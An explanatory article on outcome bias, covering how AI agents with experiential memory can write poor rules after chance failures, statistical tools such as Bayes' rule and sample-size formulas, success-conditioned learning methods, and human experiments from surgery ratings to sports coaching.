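# Outcome bias when AI systems learn rules from results

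## Decisions, results and luck

Outcome bias is the error of rating the same decision, made on the same information, as better or worse because of how it turned out. Psychologists first studied it in people. It now also matters for AI, because some systems use the results of their past decisions to write rules for future ones. Results depend partly on luck, so such a system can drop a sound practice after bad luck or keep a poor one after good luck.

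In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) devised an example to test what language models write down after a failed tool call. An AI agent has to export a company's sales records every night, using either of two tools, Ellery and Zanric, which do the same job at the same cost. In the log of past runs (a run is one attempt by an agent at a task, with its steps and its result), Ellery succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and Zanric in 145 of 240. According to the log, there have been no outages, and failures of either tool are independent one-off events. When an export fails, someone has to rerun it by hand. The agent reads the log, calls Ellery and gets the error "service temporarily unavailable".

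Calling Ellery was still the right choice, because Ellery fails about one time in six and Zanric about two times in five, and nothing in the log pointed to trouble that night. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision maker knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. An agent that called Zanric without opening the log would have decided poorly, even though it did not know Ellery's record, because it could have read the log first. The error message has no bearing on decision quality, since nobody could have read it before the call. Baron and Hershey (1988) write in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that a result cannot by itself improve a decision unless the decision maker is clairvoyant.

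In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine Amstat News, the statistician Mark Otto draws a comparison with forecasting. A forecaster has data only up to the present, so when a series of measurements suddenly jumps, the forecasts lag behind for a few periods. A curve fitted later to the whole series passes smoothly through the jump. Anyone who judged the forecasts against that curve would be faulting the forecaster for lacking data that did not yet exist.

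A decision can be good or bad, and so can its result, which gives four combinations. The counts below are the expected numbers over 240 nights with each tool, based on the log.

| | Export succeeds | Export fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision: call Ellery | Earned success, about 202 nights | Chance failure, about 38 nights |
| Poor decision: call Zanric | Lucky success, about 145 nights | Earned failure, about 95 nights |

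A chance failure is a bad result that follows a sound decision through bad luck. A lucky success is a good result that follows a poor decision through good luck. Lucky successes can be common. An agent that called Zanric every night would succeed more often than it failed, and a manager who looked only at the results might see little to criticize.

Otto thinks lucky successes do the most damage, because people reward them before noticing that the process was flawed. Baron and Hershey make the related observation that institutions seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Both points are about people, though. In Nakayashiki's experiment on language models, chance failures were the main cause of worse choices.

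Real decisions are often harder to sort than the export. Otto describes a year when American officials had to set the duck hunting season. Ponds and duck counts were low, yet the model they used prescribed another generous season. The model had a built-in learning component, and a heavy harvest in a poor year could provide it with a lot of information. The technical team followed the model to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system, and later learned that none of the regulatory teams had taken their full season. Otto leaves open whether this was a good decision or a lucky one. The two-tool example is easier because the log records the odds.

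### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Paying attention to results is not in itself a bias. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who knows nothing about a space shuttle accident except that it happened has some reason to suspect bad decisions, because the accident is a clue to what the decision makers knew or ignored. The clue loses its use once the judge has all the information that the decision maker had. If the rating of the decision still moves with the result, that is outcome bias. A reviewer who has read the export log and marks the agent down for calling Ellery is in this position. (The failure does add one observation to Ellery's record, but 202 in 241 is hardly different from 202 in 240.)

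Hindsight bias is a different error, in which people see a known result as having been more predictable than it was. It concerns the probability of the result and can occur even when there is no decision to rate. Baron and Hershey separate two ways a result can affect the verdict on a decision. It can change the verdict directly, or it can change how probable the judge thinks the result was, which then changes the verdict. Outcome bias, as they set out to measure it, is the direct effect, while hindsight bias acts through the probability. In ordinary life the two effects can add up, so telling them apart requires a case in which one of them cannot occur.

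To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey used a surgical decision. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from the operation itself. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), once after being told that the operation had succeeded and once after being told that the man had died. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, even though both versions gave the risk as 8% and the students did not have to guess how likely death had been. The test does not isolate outcome bias completely because, as Baron and Hershey concede, people may not fully believe the odds an experimenter gives them.

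Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested for hindsight bias alone. Students read a short account of the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then gave the probability of each of four endings. They did not rate any general's decision, so outcome bias could not have affected their answers. Those who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average. Those whose account ended with a sentence reporting that the British had won put it at 57%. A false report had a similar effect. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that ending at 38%, against 21% among those who had read no ending. The finding has had a mixed record since, with one successful repetition and two failed ones listed in FORRT's replication atlas entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*.

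In the export example, a reviewer who concludes from the error message that Ellery was obviously about to fail shows hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts that Ellery had an 84% chance of working, but still calls the choice a mistake because the export failed, shows outcome bias.

### Agents, memory and the five stages

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. A language model agent is such a model connected to tools and run in a loop. At each step, the model receives the task and the current situation and outputs an action, such as calling Ellery. Other software carries out the action and returns the result as text for the next step.

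The model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one session to the next. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, identifies this as a reason agents repeat their errors. The usual remedy is a store outside the model. Before acting, the agent retrieves the entries relevant to its situation and reads them along with its standing instructions and current observations. The agent learns by changing what it will read next time, while the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

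Experiential memory is the kind of agent memory that matters for outcome bias. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes it as past runs, strategies and results in a durable form that an agent can retrieve for later tasks. Other memory stores hold facts about a user or a long conversation. Experiential memory may keep step-by-step records of whole runs, as well as lessons, which are advice that a model writes from one or more past runs for later use. A rule is any stored instruction meant to govern later decisions, including a lesson, a line in a prompt or an article of a written constitution for an AI system.

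A rule-learning pipeline draws rules from past decisions and uses them to guide later ones. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example for agents that browse the web and repair software. This pipeline has five stages, and luck can enter at each.

1. Record. The agent finishes a run, and the system keeps the steps and the result. Luck enters because the same agent can attempt the same task twice and succeed only once: when Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, sent an agent without memory through the same 180 web tasks three times, its best and worst success rates lay 4.4 percentage points apart.
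2. Judge. In ReasoningBank a language model reads the run and labels it a success or a failure, with no correct answer to check against. Luck enters because a chance failure and a blunder receive the same label.
3. Write. A model turns the run into lessons, looking for strategies worth repeating after a success and for pitfalls after a failure. Luck enters when a model that has to explain a failure finds a fault where there was only misfortune.
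4. Accept. ReasoningBank simply adds each new lesson to the store, whereas Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose to try each one out first and reject those that fail. Luck enters even with a trial, since a rule can score better by chance and bring no real improvement, and adopting such a rule is a false acceptance.
5. Reuse. When a new task arrives, the system searches for lessons from similar tasks and puts them into the agent's instructions. Luck enters because early results shape the lessons that later runs read, and those runs produce lessons in their turn; with ReasoningBank switched on, Ye and colleagues saw the gap on the same 180 tasks widen to 7.8 points.

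The judge stage is where a pipeline could assess a decision separately from its result. A decision-quality review does this by examining the information, alternatives and reasoning behind the decision. For the failed export, the review would cover whether the agent read the log, considered both tools and had a good reason for choosing Ellery. The agent did all three, so there would be nothing to correct.

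People build these pipelines because the lessons can help. Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank raised the share of web tasks that the agent completed from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues, who started from a stronger agent, measured an average gain of 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance over three repetitions. Neither figure isolates the effect of luck on the lessons, and a store with many useful lessons and some harmful ones can still produce an average gain.

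### Why a written rule matters more than one misjudgement

When a student in the surgery experiment rates the physician too harshly, the error affects only that rating. But suppose the export agent, after its one failure, stores the lesson "Use Zanric for the nightly export". If it follows that rule for the next 240 nights, we would expect about 95 failures based on the log, compared with about 38 if it had used Ellery. Someone would have to rerun about 57 more exports by hand. The mistake is also hard to detect, because Zanric works on most nights and the agent no longer gathers results from Ellery that could show it to be better.

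Someone could catch the error by checking the original run, but the form of a lesson makes that unlikely. A ReasoningBank lesson consists of a title, a one-sentence description and a short statement of the advice, and it leaves out the low-level details of the run. Luo and colleagues describe how a stored reflection becomes separate from the run that produced it, and they count this as an advantage because the reflection leaves out the noise of the original. If the lesson came from a chance failure, however, the details that would expose it, such as the 202 successes and the word "temporarily" in the error message, can disappear along with the noise.

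A model can also apply a lesson to situations the lesson wasn't meant to cover. In one example from Nakayashiki, the better of two backup tools had failed by chance, and the model wrote that after an error the agent should immediately try the other tool in the same run. That advice is sensible when a run allows a second attempt. But a fresh session of the same model, starting a new run, took it as a reason to call the worse tool first.

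Tang and colleagues studied this kind of spread more systematically. After each completed task, they had an agent write a free-form lesson, added it to the agent's memory and measured how its scores changed on several groups of tasks. Some tasks closely resembled the original, some resembled it only on the surface, so that the lesson did not apply, and others were tasks the agent could already solve. Lessons often helped on the closely related tasks and did harm on the superficially similar ones. Broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones, including on tasks the agent could already solve. Errors could accumulate as the agent added lessons to its memory, especially when the only test for keeping a lesson was whether it improved performance on the task it came from.

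Many of the harmful lessons in that study contained a valid rule that was too broad, and narrowing the conditions for using them could keep the benefit while reducing the harm. Narrowing would not fix "Use Zanric for the nightly export", because that rule is wrong even for the task it came from.

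## How much one result says about a decision

The lesson "Use Zanric for the nightly export" rests on one failed run. How far one run should change a judge's mind depends on what the judge knew beforehand, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. To find the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E, take its probability beforehand, multiply by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and divide by how likely the evidence was overall:

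P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given".

### With the log and without it

Suppose a judge has the log and wants to know how reliable Ellery is. The failed export lowers its recorded success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%. (A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives 83.9% and 83.5%.) Zanric is still far behind at 60.4%. If neither tool's true rate changes, Ellery would have to fail 95 times in a row before its recorded rate fell below Zanric's. Nakayashiki ensured this stability by accepting a test case only if the better tool would stay at least 10 percentage points ahead after one more failure of its own and one more success of the other.

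A second judge knows how reliable the tools are but not which one the agent called, and sees only whether the export arrived. If this judge starts at even odds, the calculation is:

P(Ellery | success) = (0.5 × 0.842) / (0.5 × 0.842 + 0.5 × 0.604) ≈ 0.58

P(Ellery | failure) = (0.5 × 0.158) / (0.5 × 0.158 + 0.5 × 0.396) ≈ 0.29

So the result carries some information about the decision here. A failure is stronger evidence than a success, because a failure is 2.5 times as likely with Zanric as with Ellery, while a success is only 1.4 times as likely with Ellery as with Zanric. Still, a judge who called every success a good decision and every failure a poor one would be right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

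The probability that a failure followed a bad decision depends heavily on how often the agent decides well. Suppose the agent reads the log and calls the better tool, Ellery, 95% of the time. After a failure, the probability that it called Ellery is still 88%, so most of its failures are due to chance.

### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey sort information into three kinds: what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. Only the judge knows the result, but it can be a clue to what the decision maker knew, as with the space shuttle accident. They discuss an experiment in which nurses read about a colleague who had left a bed railing down. In some versions, the patient fell out. Knowing about the fall changed the nurses' estimates of how likely it had been. That may have been hindsight bias, but Baron and Hershey point out that it may also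 have been a sensible inference, since the fall suggests that the patient may not have been alert, which the colleague could have noticed. Results are most useful as clues when the decision maker knows much more than the judge, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead the judge about it.

Results can also improve the next decision, but only within a series of similar decisions. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone draws cards from a deck without knowing what share are red. If every share is equally likely beforehand, drawing one red card raises the expected share from a half to two-thirds. Someone who draws from an ordinary deck, putting the card back each time, learns nothing about the share because it is already known. A tool that nobody has tried is like the unknown deck, while Ellery, with 240 recorded runs, is much closer to the ordinary one.

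Known odds can also change. The export log rules this out when it states that failures are independent, but Nakayashiki left that statement out of half the test cases. In those cases, a failure could be a sign of a current fault, so Nakayashiki counts a switch to the worse tool as a departure from the log-based benchmark rather than a clear error.

Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that Ellery has broken down and will fail every time until someone repairs it. After one failure, the chance of a breakdown rises to 6%, and Ellery still has a 79% chance of working on the next run. After a second failure, the chance of a breakdown is 29%, and Ellery's chance of working drops to 60%, about level with Zanric. With fixed success rates, it took 95 straight failures to reach that point. An agent that dismissed every failure as bad luck would therefore also be making a mistake.

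Researchers have disagreed about what a study must show to establish that judging decisions by their results is a bias. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) examined when such judgment is justified. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, wrote that they had criticized earlier research for failing to establish that it was a bias. He objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". He also held that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias.

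Reasoning from "poor decisions tend to end badly" and "this ended badly" to "this was probably a poor decision" does have that form. It fails for the careful agent above, whose failures mostly follow good decisions. But a judge who accounts for the starting odds of a poor decision is applying Bayes' rule, and the conclusion is correct for the agent that picks each tool half the time.

### Paying for results

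Economists faced the same problem when designing pay. An employer often cannot see how an employee acted and has to rely on results that depend partly on luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the exact condition under which more information improves a contract that would otherwise depend on the payoff alone. This became known as the informativeness principle, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* states it as the rule that a contract should include every signal informative about the agent's effort.

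Suppose an employee's pay already depends on a measure x, and the employer could also use a second measure y. Adding y is worthless if, for any given x, the probability of each value of y is the same whatever the employee did. A manager who sees only whether the export arrived has reason to let pay depend on it. But if the manager can see which tool the employee called and what the employee read first, the result adds no information about the employee's conduct. Basing pay on the result would then only expose the employee to luck, and employees want extra pay for bearing risk.

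VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that many real contracts do not follow the principle. Companies often fail to adjust a chief executive's bonus for the performance of other firms in the industry. When oil prices rise, most oil companies do well, so an unadjusted bonus partly rewards the executive for the oil price.

A pay contract also has a different purpose from a verdict on a decision. The employer sets the terms in advance to give the employee a reason to take care, and may keep to them after a bad result even while believing that the employee chose well. Baron and Hershey similarly allow that punishing people more severely for worse consequences can set a clearer precedent for others, even when the judge knows exactly what the person knew. Neither argument justifies rating the decision itself lower, or writing a lesson that would lead the next agent to choose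 differently. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes moving from models focused narrowly on pay for results to ones in which employees have several tasks and firms also use nonfinancial incentives.

### How many results it takes

Without a log, the agent would have to learn the tools' reliability from its own runs. Suppose it tried each tool once and kept whichever worked. It would settle on Ellery 33% of the time and on Zanric 10% of the time. In the remaining 57% of cases, both tools would work or both would fail, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

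Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of runs, n, that each option needs:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the options were equally good, the test would wrongly indicate a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of the assumed size four times in five.

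The agent needs about 54 runs of each tool to tell an 84% success rate from a 60% one, which takes three and a half months at one export a night. To tell 84% from 82%, it needs about 5,500 runs of each, or 30 years of nightly exports. The number of runs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap one-twelfth as large takes about a hundred times as many runs. Very few users of an agent will ever have enough runs of one task to confirm by results alone that a lesson improves its success rate by two points.

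The formula also assumes a single planned comparison between similar cases. Picking the best-scoring of many rules makes it more likely that the chosen rule scored well by luck. And if doctors give one treatment mainly to sicker patients, comparing the results can be misleading even with a very large number of cases.

One way to need fewer runs is to hold luck fixed. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Luck, Different Choice* while training agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Such training requires working out which of an agent's choices deserve credit for a right answer. A language model picks its words partly at random, so if the agent starts again from one choice and tries something else, the later steps also differ by luck. Surio and colleagues instead replaced one choice and reused the same random numbers for all the later steps.

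With this method, the number of reruns needed to detect an advantage grows with the inverse of the advantage's size instead of the inverse square, as long as the worse choice rarely comes out ahead under the same luck. Credit went in the wrong direction for 6.9% of choices, compared with 21.7% with independent reruns. The method requires the search engine, the documents and the grader to respond the same way each time. It would not work for the export agent, because nobody can rerun last night with the same server faults.

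### Copying what came before success

A simpler way to learn from results is to collect the runs that went well and imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that training a language model on its own highest-scoring outputs is now a core part of how developers refine these models. A written lesson that recommends whatever a successful agent did applies the same method. Because this method discards the failures, it can lead an agent to imitate runs that succeeded through luck rather than skill.

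Suppose an agent can choose between a certain payoff of 5 and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average payoff is 1. In 1,000 past runs the agent chose each option half the time, so about 500 runs earned 5, 50 earned 10 and 450 earned nothing. If someone who wants the best results trains the agent to copy only the runs that earned 10, it will always gamble, because all 50 of those runs were gambles. Its average payoff will then fall from 3 to 1. More data would not fix this, since a million past runs would include about 50,000 that earned 10, all of them gambles.

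Bayes' rule gives the probability that the copying agent will choose an action a:

P(a | success) = P(a) × P(success | a) / P(success)

P(a) is how often the original agent chose action a. If success means earning 10, the sure option cannot succeed, so it is excluded.

In 2022 this problem affected a popular family of methods, the best known of which was Decision Transformer. These methods trained a model on past runs to predict the next action from the current situation and the total reward the run went on to earn. To use the model, an operator specified a high reward and had the model take the actions it predicted. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that this can fail in a random environment, however much data there is. One of the paper's tests had a safe action that always earned 1 and a gamble that earned 1 half the time but lost 2.5 on average. A third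 of the runs that earned 1 had taken the gamble, so a model given a target of 1 would gamble a third of the time and lose 0.17 on average. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, training on all 5 million steps of data gave no better results than training on 5% of them.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts past runs into groups according to what the agent did. The training penalizes any grouping that helps to predict chance events in the environment, so winning and losing gambles should end up together. ESPER then replaces each run's reward with its group's average and trains the model on those averages. In the example with the sure 5, every gamble would be labeled 1 and every safe run 5, so a model asked for 5 would take the safe option. On Paster and colleagues' own gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, while Decision Transformer earned −0.02. On the game 2048, the scores were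 0.81 and 0.57. Conservative Q-Learning, an established method that estimates the average value of each action, also earned 1.0 on the gambling task, so the data was enough to learn the best choice. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to settings.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) proved in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that asking for a high reward gives near-optimal behavior if the environment is almost free of chance and the past runs include enough examples of the reward requested. They also found cases where no choice of target reward helps. Suppose the agent that produced the past runs took a good option, with a 90% success rate, only one time in ten, and otherwise took a bad option with a 10% success rate. Successes with each option then make up 9% of all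 runs, so an agent that copies successes will still take the bad option half the time, because the original agent took it so often.

Later in 2022, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues criticized ESPER in *Dichotomy of Control* for ignoring randomness in the rewards and for treating two very different behaviors as one when their average rewards match. Their method gives each run a learned label that may describe the agent's later actions but must not help predict chance events. It then picks the label with the highest average reward.

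According to Russo's paper, an agent that copies its successful runs exactly cannot get worse if success is the true goal, but it may barely improve. If the export agent had called each tool half the time, copying its successful runs would lead it to call Ellery on 58% of nights, the same figure as in the Bayesian calculation. Its success rate would rise from 72.3% to 74.2%, whereas calling Ellery every time would give 84.2%. For a single choice like this one, the relative gain equals the squared ratio of the spread in the options' success rates to their average, so the gain is smaller when those rates are closer together.

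The gamble is different because the true goal was a high average, which the cutoff at 10 replaced. Russo's solution is to count each run as a success with a probability proportional to its payoff. In the example, this would count half of the 500 safe runs and all 50 winning gambles, so the copying agent would take the safe option five times in six and earn 4.33 on average. A cutoff can sometimes do better. Russo simulated 100 options, where one reliably returned about 0.9 and the others averaged 0.5 but swung between extremes. Moderately high cutoffs favored the reliable option more strongly than proportional counting did, but very high ones favored the volatile options and made performance worse.

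Russo's guarantee covers exact copying, as if the agent had unlimited data, and he leaves the effects of small samples mostly open. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect an agent that writes a lesson after one or two runs. If that agent happened to try Ellery on a bad night and Zanric on a good one, it would have only Zanric's success to copy.

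## Experiments on people who know how things turned out

Psychologists and economists usually measure outcome bias by keeping a choice and the information behind it the same and changing only the outcome. Students, doctors, coaches and journalists have all judged decisions differently depending on the outcome, though the effect is easier to explain without bias in some studies than in others.

### Surgery, roulette and card decks

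The bypass case comes from the first of Baron and Hershey's five studies. That study used 15 medical cases, 14 of which formed seven pairs. The two cases in each pair differed only in whether the treatment worked. Each of the 20 students rated every case, with the two versions of a pair spaced well apart. On a scale from −3 to 3, the version in which the treatment worked scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated that version higher in 44% of pairs and the other version higher in 9%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the study may have understated the effect.

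Some students might have assumed that a physician knew more than the description said. Baron and Hershey therefore included versions in which the patient made the choice himself. The gap between success and failure was smaller for patients (0.48) than for physicians (0.80), but it did not disappear.

The later studies changed the decisions and the questions.

| Study | Students | Decisions | What students rated | Effect of a good result |
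|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Surgery and medical tests | The decision, from −3 to 3 | 0.7 points higher |
| 2 | 41 | Surgery and medical tests | The decision, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money | The decision, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
| 4 | 29 | Surgery and medical tests | The decision, from −30 to 30, and the physician's competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 and 3.4 points higher |
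| 5 | 111 | Choices between two decks of cards | Willingness to let another student choose for them | 18 students became more willing after wins, 5 after losses |

The second study tested whether knowing a result draws people's attention to the arguments that it supports. If a patient died during an operation, for example, the risk of death might seem a stronger argument against surgery. Students rated the decision and the importance of such arguments. The expected pattern appeared in cases where physicians had chosen surgery, but not in cases where patients had chosen it or in cases about medical tests. Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference.

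Students may have doubted that the medical descriptions gave them all the facts, since real medical decisions are rarely so simple. The third study therefore used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On average, students approved of his decision to gamble when he won (a rating of 7.5) and disapproved of it when he lost (−6.5).

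The students' ratings also depended on how the option he rejected would have turned out. When he took the safe $200 and then learned that the gamble would have lost, his choice scored 15.1, compared with 9.3 when he learned that it would have won. Baron and Hershey compare this with investors who follow the price of a stock they decided not to buy and feel pleased with themselves when it falls.

Students might have taken a "bad decision" to mean one that ended badly, as it can in everyday speech. In the fourth study, Baron and Hershey therefore asked at the end whether results should count, and they analyzed only the ratings of students who said no. They also asked how competent the physician would be in future. They told students that hospital staff performed the operation and that the physician had no say in who did it, so surgical skill was not a reason to rate the physician higher or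 lower. Both ratings were still higher for physicians whose patients did well, although the differences were small.

The fifth study gave students a good reason to rate the unlucky person higher. Students in Baron's course on thinking and decision making imagined another student choosing between two decks on behalf of them both. A red card would win them $20 each, and a black card nothing. One deck was half red, and the other, a "mystery deck", had an unknown share of red cards. The imagined student drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times. Each participant read about only one of these results.

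If the mystery deck came first, a red card would be a reason to draw from it again, and a black card would be a reason to switch. The other student switched either way, so the one who lost had decided better than the one who won. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the other student decide and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of the students in each group did not change their minds.

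Most of the students who discussed the matter said that results should not affect the ratings. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in the first study, and seven held this view while one was unsure. Four of the eight said results had not influenced them, but all four had given higher average ratings to the cases that ended well, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. In the fourth study, many students admitted that results had influenced them and said they had not thought about the issue until they read the closing questions.

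### Repeating the bypass case with 692 people

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each participant read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed. Before giving a rating, participants had to answer four questions about the case correctly, including one about the 8% death rate.

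The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, while the patient's decision scored 1.76 and 0.90. In standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary, the gap was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures too closely, because the original participants rated both versions and could remember their earlier answers. Even after a failure, the average rating stayed on the "correct" side of the scale, so the result mostly changed how strongly people approved of the decision.

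Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of the new participants thought that results should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), their average answer was 4.44 after a success and 4.20 after a failure. Only 44 said that results probably or definitely should not count, and they still showed the bias. Their average ratings were 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

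For everyone else, the study cannot separate an error of judgment from a different understanding of the task. Someone who thinks evaluating a decision includes considering how it turned out has followed the instructions as they understood them. However, only about one participant in six mentioned the result when explaining their rating. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so it is also unclear whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

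### Anesthesiologists, coaches and soccer players

Professional reviewers might be less prone to outcome bias than students or online volunteers. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested 112 practicing anesthesiologists with 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study, and Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* reports that each saw only one version of a case. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

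Changing the injury in a case from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The shift in both directions shows that the original cases with permanent injuries did not simply involve worse care. Severity had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs.

However, these cases did not give exact odds, so a reviewer might have taken a permanent injury as a sign of something missing from the summary, such as a slow response to a falling oxygen level. That inference would be reasonable with an ordinary patient file, but here the researchers had changed the injury themselves. Cooper also reports that pairs of reviewers who read the same insurance claims agreed only slightly about the care when the injury was temporary. The result may have influenced the verdict more because reviewers agreed so little on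 what counts as good care.

Sports provide evidence from outside the laboratory. A basketball team that loses by one point has played about as well as one that wins by one point. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) used this similarity to study coaches in the NBA, the American professional league. Price explains in *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article about the research, that teams that won or lost by one point had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. Yet in data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

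*"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, a press release from the economists' university, BYU, gives a larger difference. It reports changes after a third of narrow losses and a quarter of narrow wins, a relative increase of about 33%. Changes are more common after narrow losses in both accounts, but the size of the difference is somewhat uncertain.

The economists' second test used free throws, the unopposed shots a team gets after certain fouls. A coach cannot control how well the other team shoots them, and opponents' accuracy varies unpredictably from game to game. Betting odds barely predict it. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but the coaches were responding to something close to pure luck.

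Changing a line-up is closer than giving a rating to what happens in a rule-learning pipeline, because the coach acts on his verdict in the next game. BYU reports that, in the economists' model, such hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team each season. Lefgren, Platt and Price found the same tendency among professional American football coaches in a 2011 working paper. A coach might also change the line-up for reasons other than bias, such as to satisfy an impatient owner. Price points out that at least one NBA coach had lost his job in midseason in nearly every one of the previous 46 years.

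In soccer, a shot that hits the goalpost can bounce into the net or back onto the field, and the player has almost no control over which. Gauriot and Page (2019) used such shots in *Fooled by Performance Randomness* to measure how people reward lucky success. The two economists write in The Conversation that 2,387 of the shots went in and 10,679 bounced away. They matched each goal with misses from within 45 centimeters of the same place on the field, and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance.

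Scorers nevertheless received much higher match ratings from sports journalists, and their coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. Better play afterward did not explain the difference. The extra playing time is harder to defend than the higher ratings. A journalist could argue that a goal helps the team however it comes about, but a lucky bounce gives the coach no reason to expect more from the scorer in the next match.

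### When the judge can see the effort

Studies of real coaches and doctors cannot establish everything the judge knew or suspected. *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) avoided this problem with a game in which one player could see exactly how much another had done to help. The first part involved 266 students at two American universities. "Blue" players were in the position of an employer and "Green" players in that of an employee.

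Blue started with $7 and one winning number on a six-sided die, and would receive another $6 if a winning number came up. Green started with $13 and could buy Blue up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each. Green most often bought two, which gave Blue an even chance of winning. Blue always learned how many numbers Green had bought, and could then pay to reduce Green's earnings by up to $4, at 25 cents per dollar.

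Since the die decided the rest, the roll contained no information about Green's effort. But when Blue saw the roll before choosing a penalty, the average penalty was about $1.50 after a loss and $0.50 after a win. An unlucky roll increased the penalty as much as a 1.4 standard deviation drop in Green's effort. When Blue chose the penalty before seeing the roll, penalties were twice as responsive to Green's effort.

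Penalties made Green try harder when Green had bought fewer than four numbers. Each dollar of penalty then raised the next purchase by an average of 0.12 numbers. But when Green had already bought all four and was punished for bad luck, each dollar lowered the next purchase by 0.19 numbers.

Blue players could have avoided the bias by not looking at the roll, but nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% were willing to pay to look. Green players were more astute. When they decided whether Blue would see the roll in advance, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad luck, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal it.

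Brownback and Kuhn then replaced Blue as the judge with online participants who had no stake in the roll and had to spend their own money to penalize Green. An unlucky roll affected their penalties as much as it had affected Blue's, again equivalent to a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations, so an independent reviewer would not have removed the bias.

### Fischhoff's three hindsight experiments

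The judges in the gambling and dice studies knew the odds, but Fischhoff studied people who had to estimate the odds themselves. In his first experiment, about the war between the British and the Gurkhas, being told an ending led readers to rate it as more likely and changed which facts in the account they considered relevant.

A higher estimate may be reasonable. The account was short, and someone who reads that the British won might infer that they had advantages it left out. The first experiment therefore cannot distinguish hindsight bias from sensible learning.

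To deal with this, Fischhoff asked readers in the second experiment, who knew the ending, to answer as they would have without it. In the third, he asked such readers to predict the answers of other students who had not read the ending. Both times, they gave the reported ending a higher probability than did students who did not know it. The ending could not have informed those other students' answers, because they had only the same short account of what came before. The readers apparently did not realize how much the ending had changed their view.

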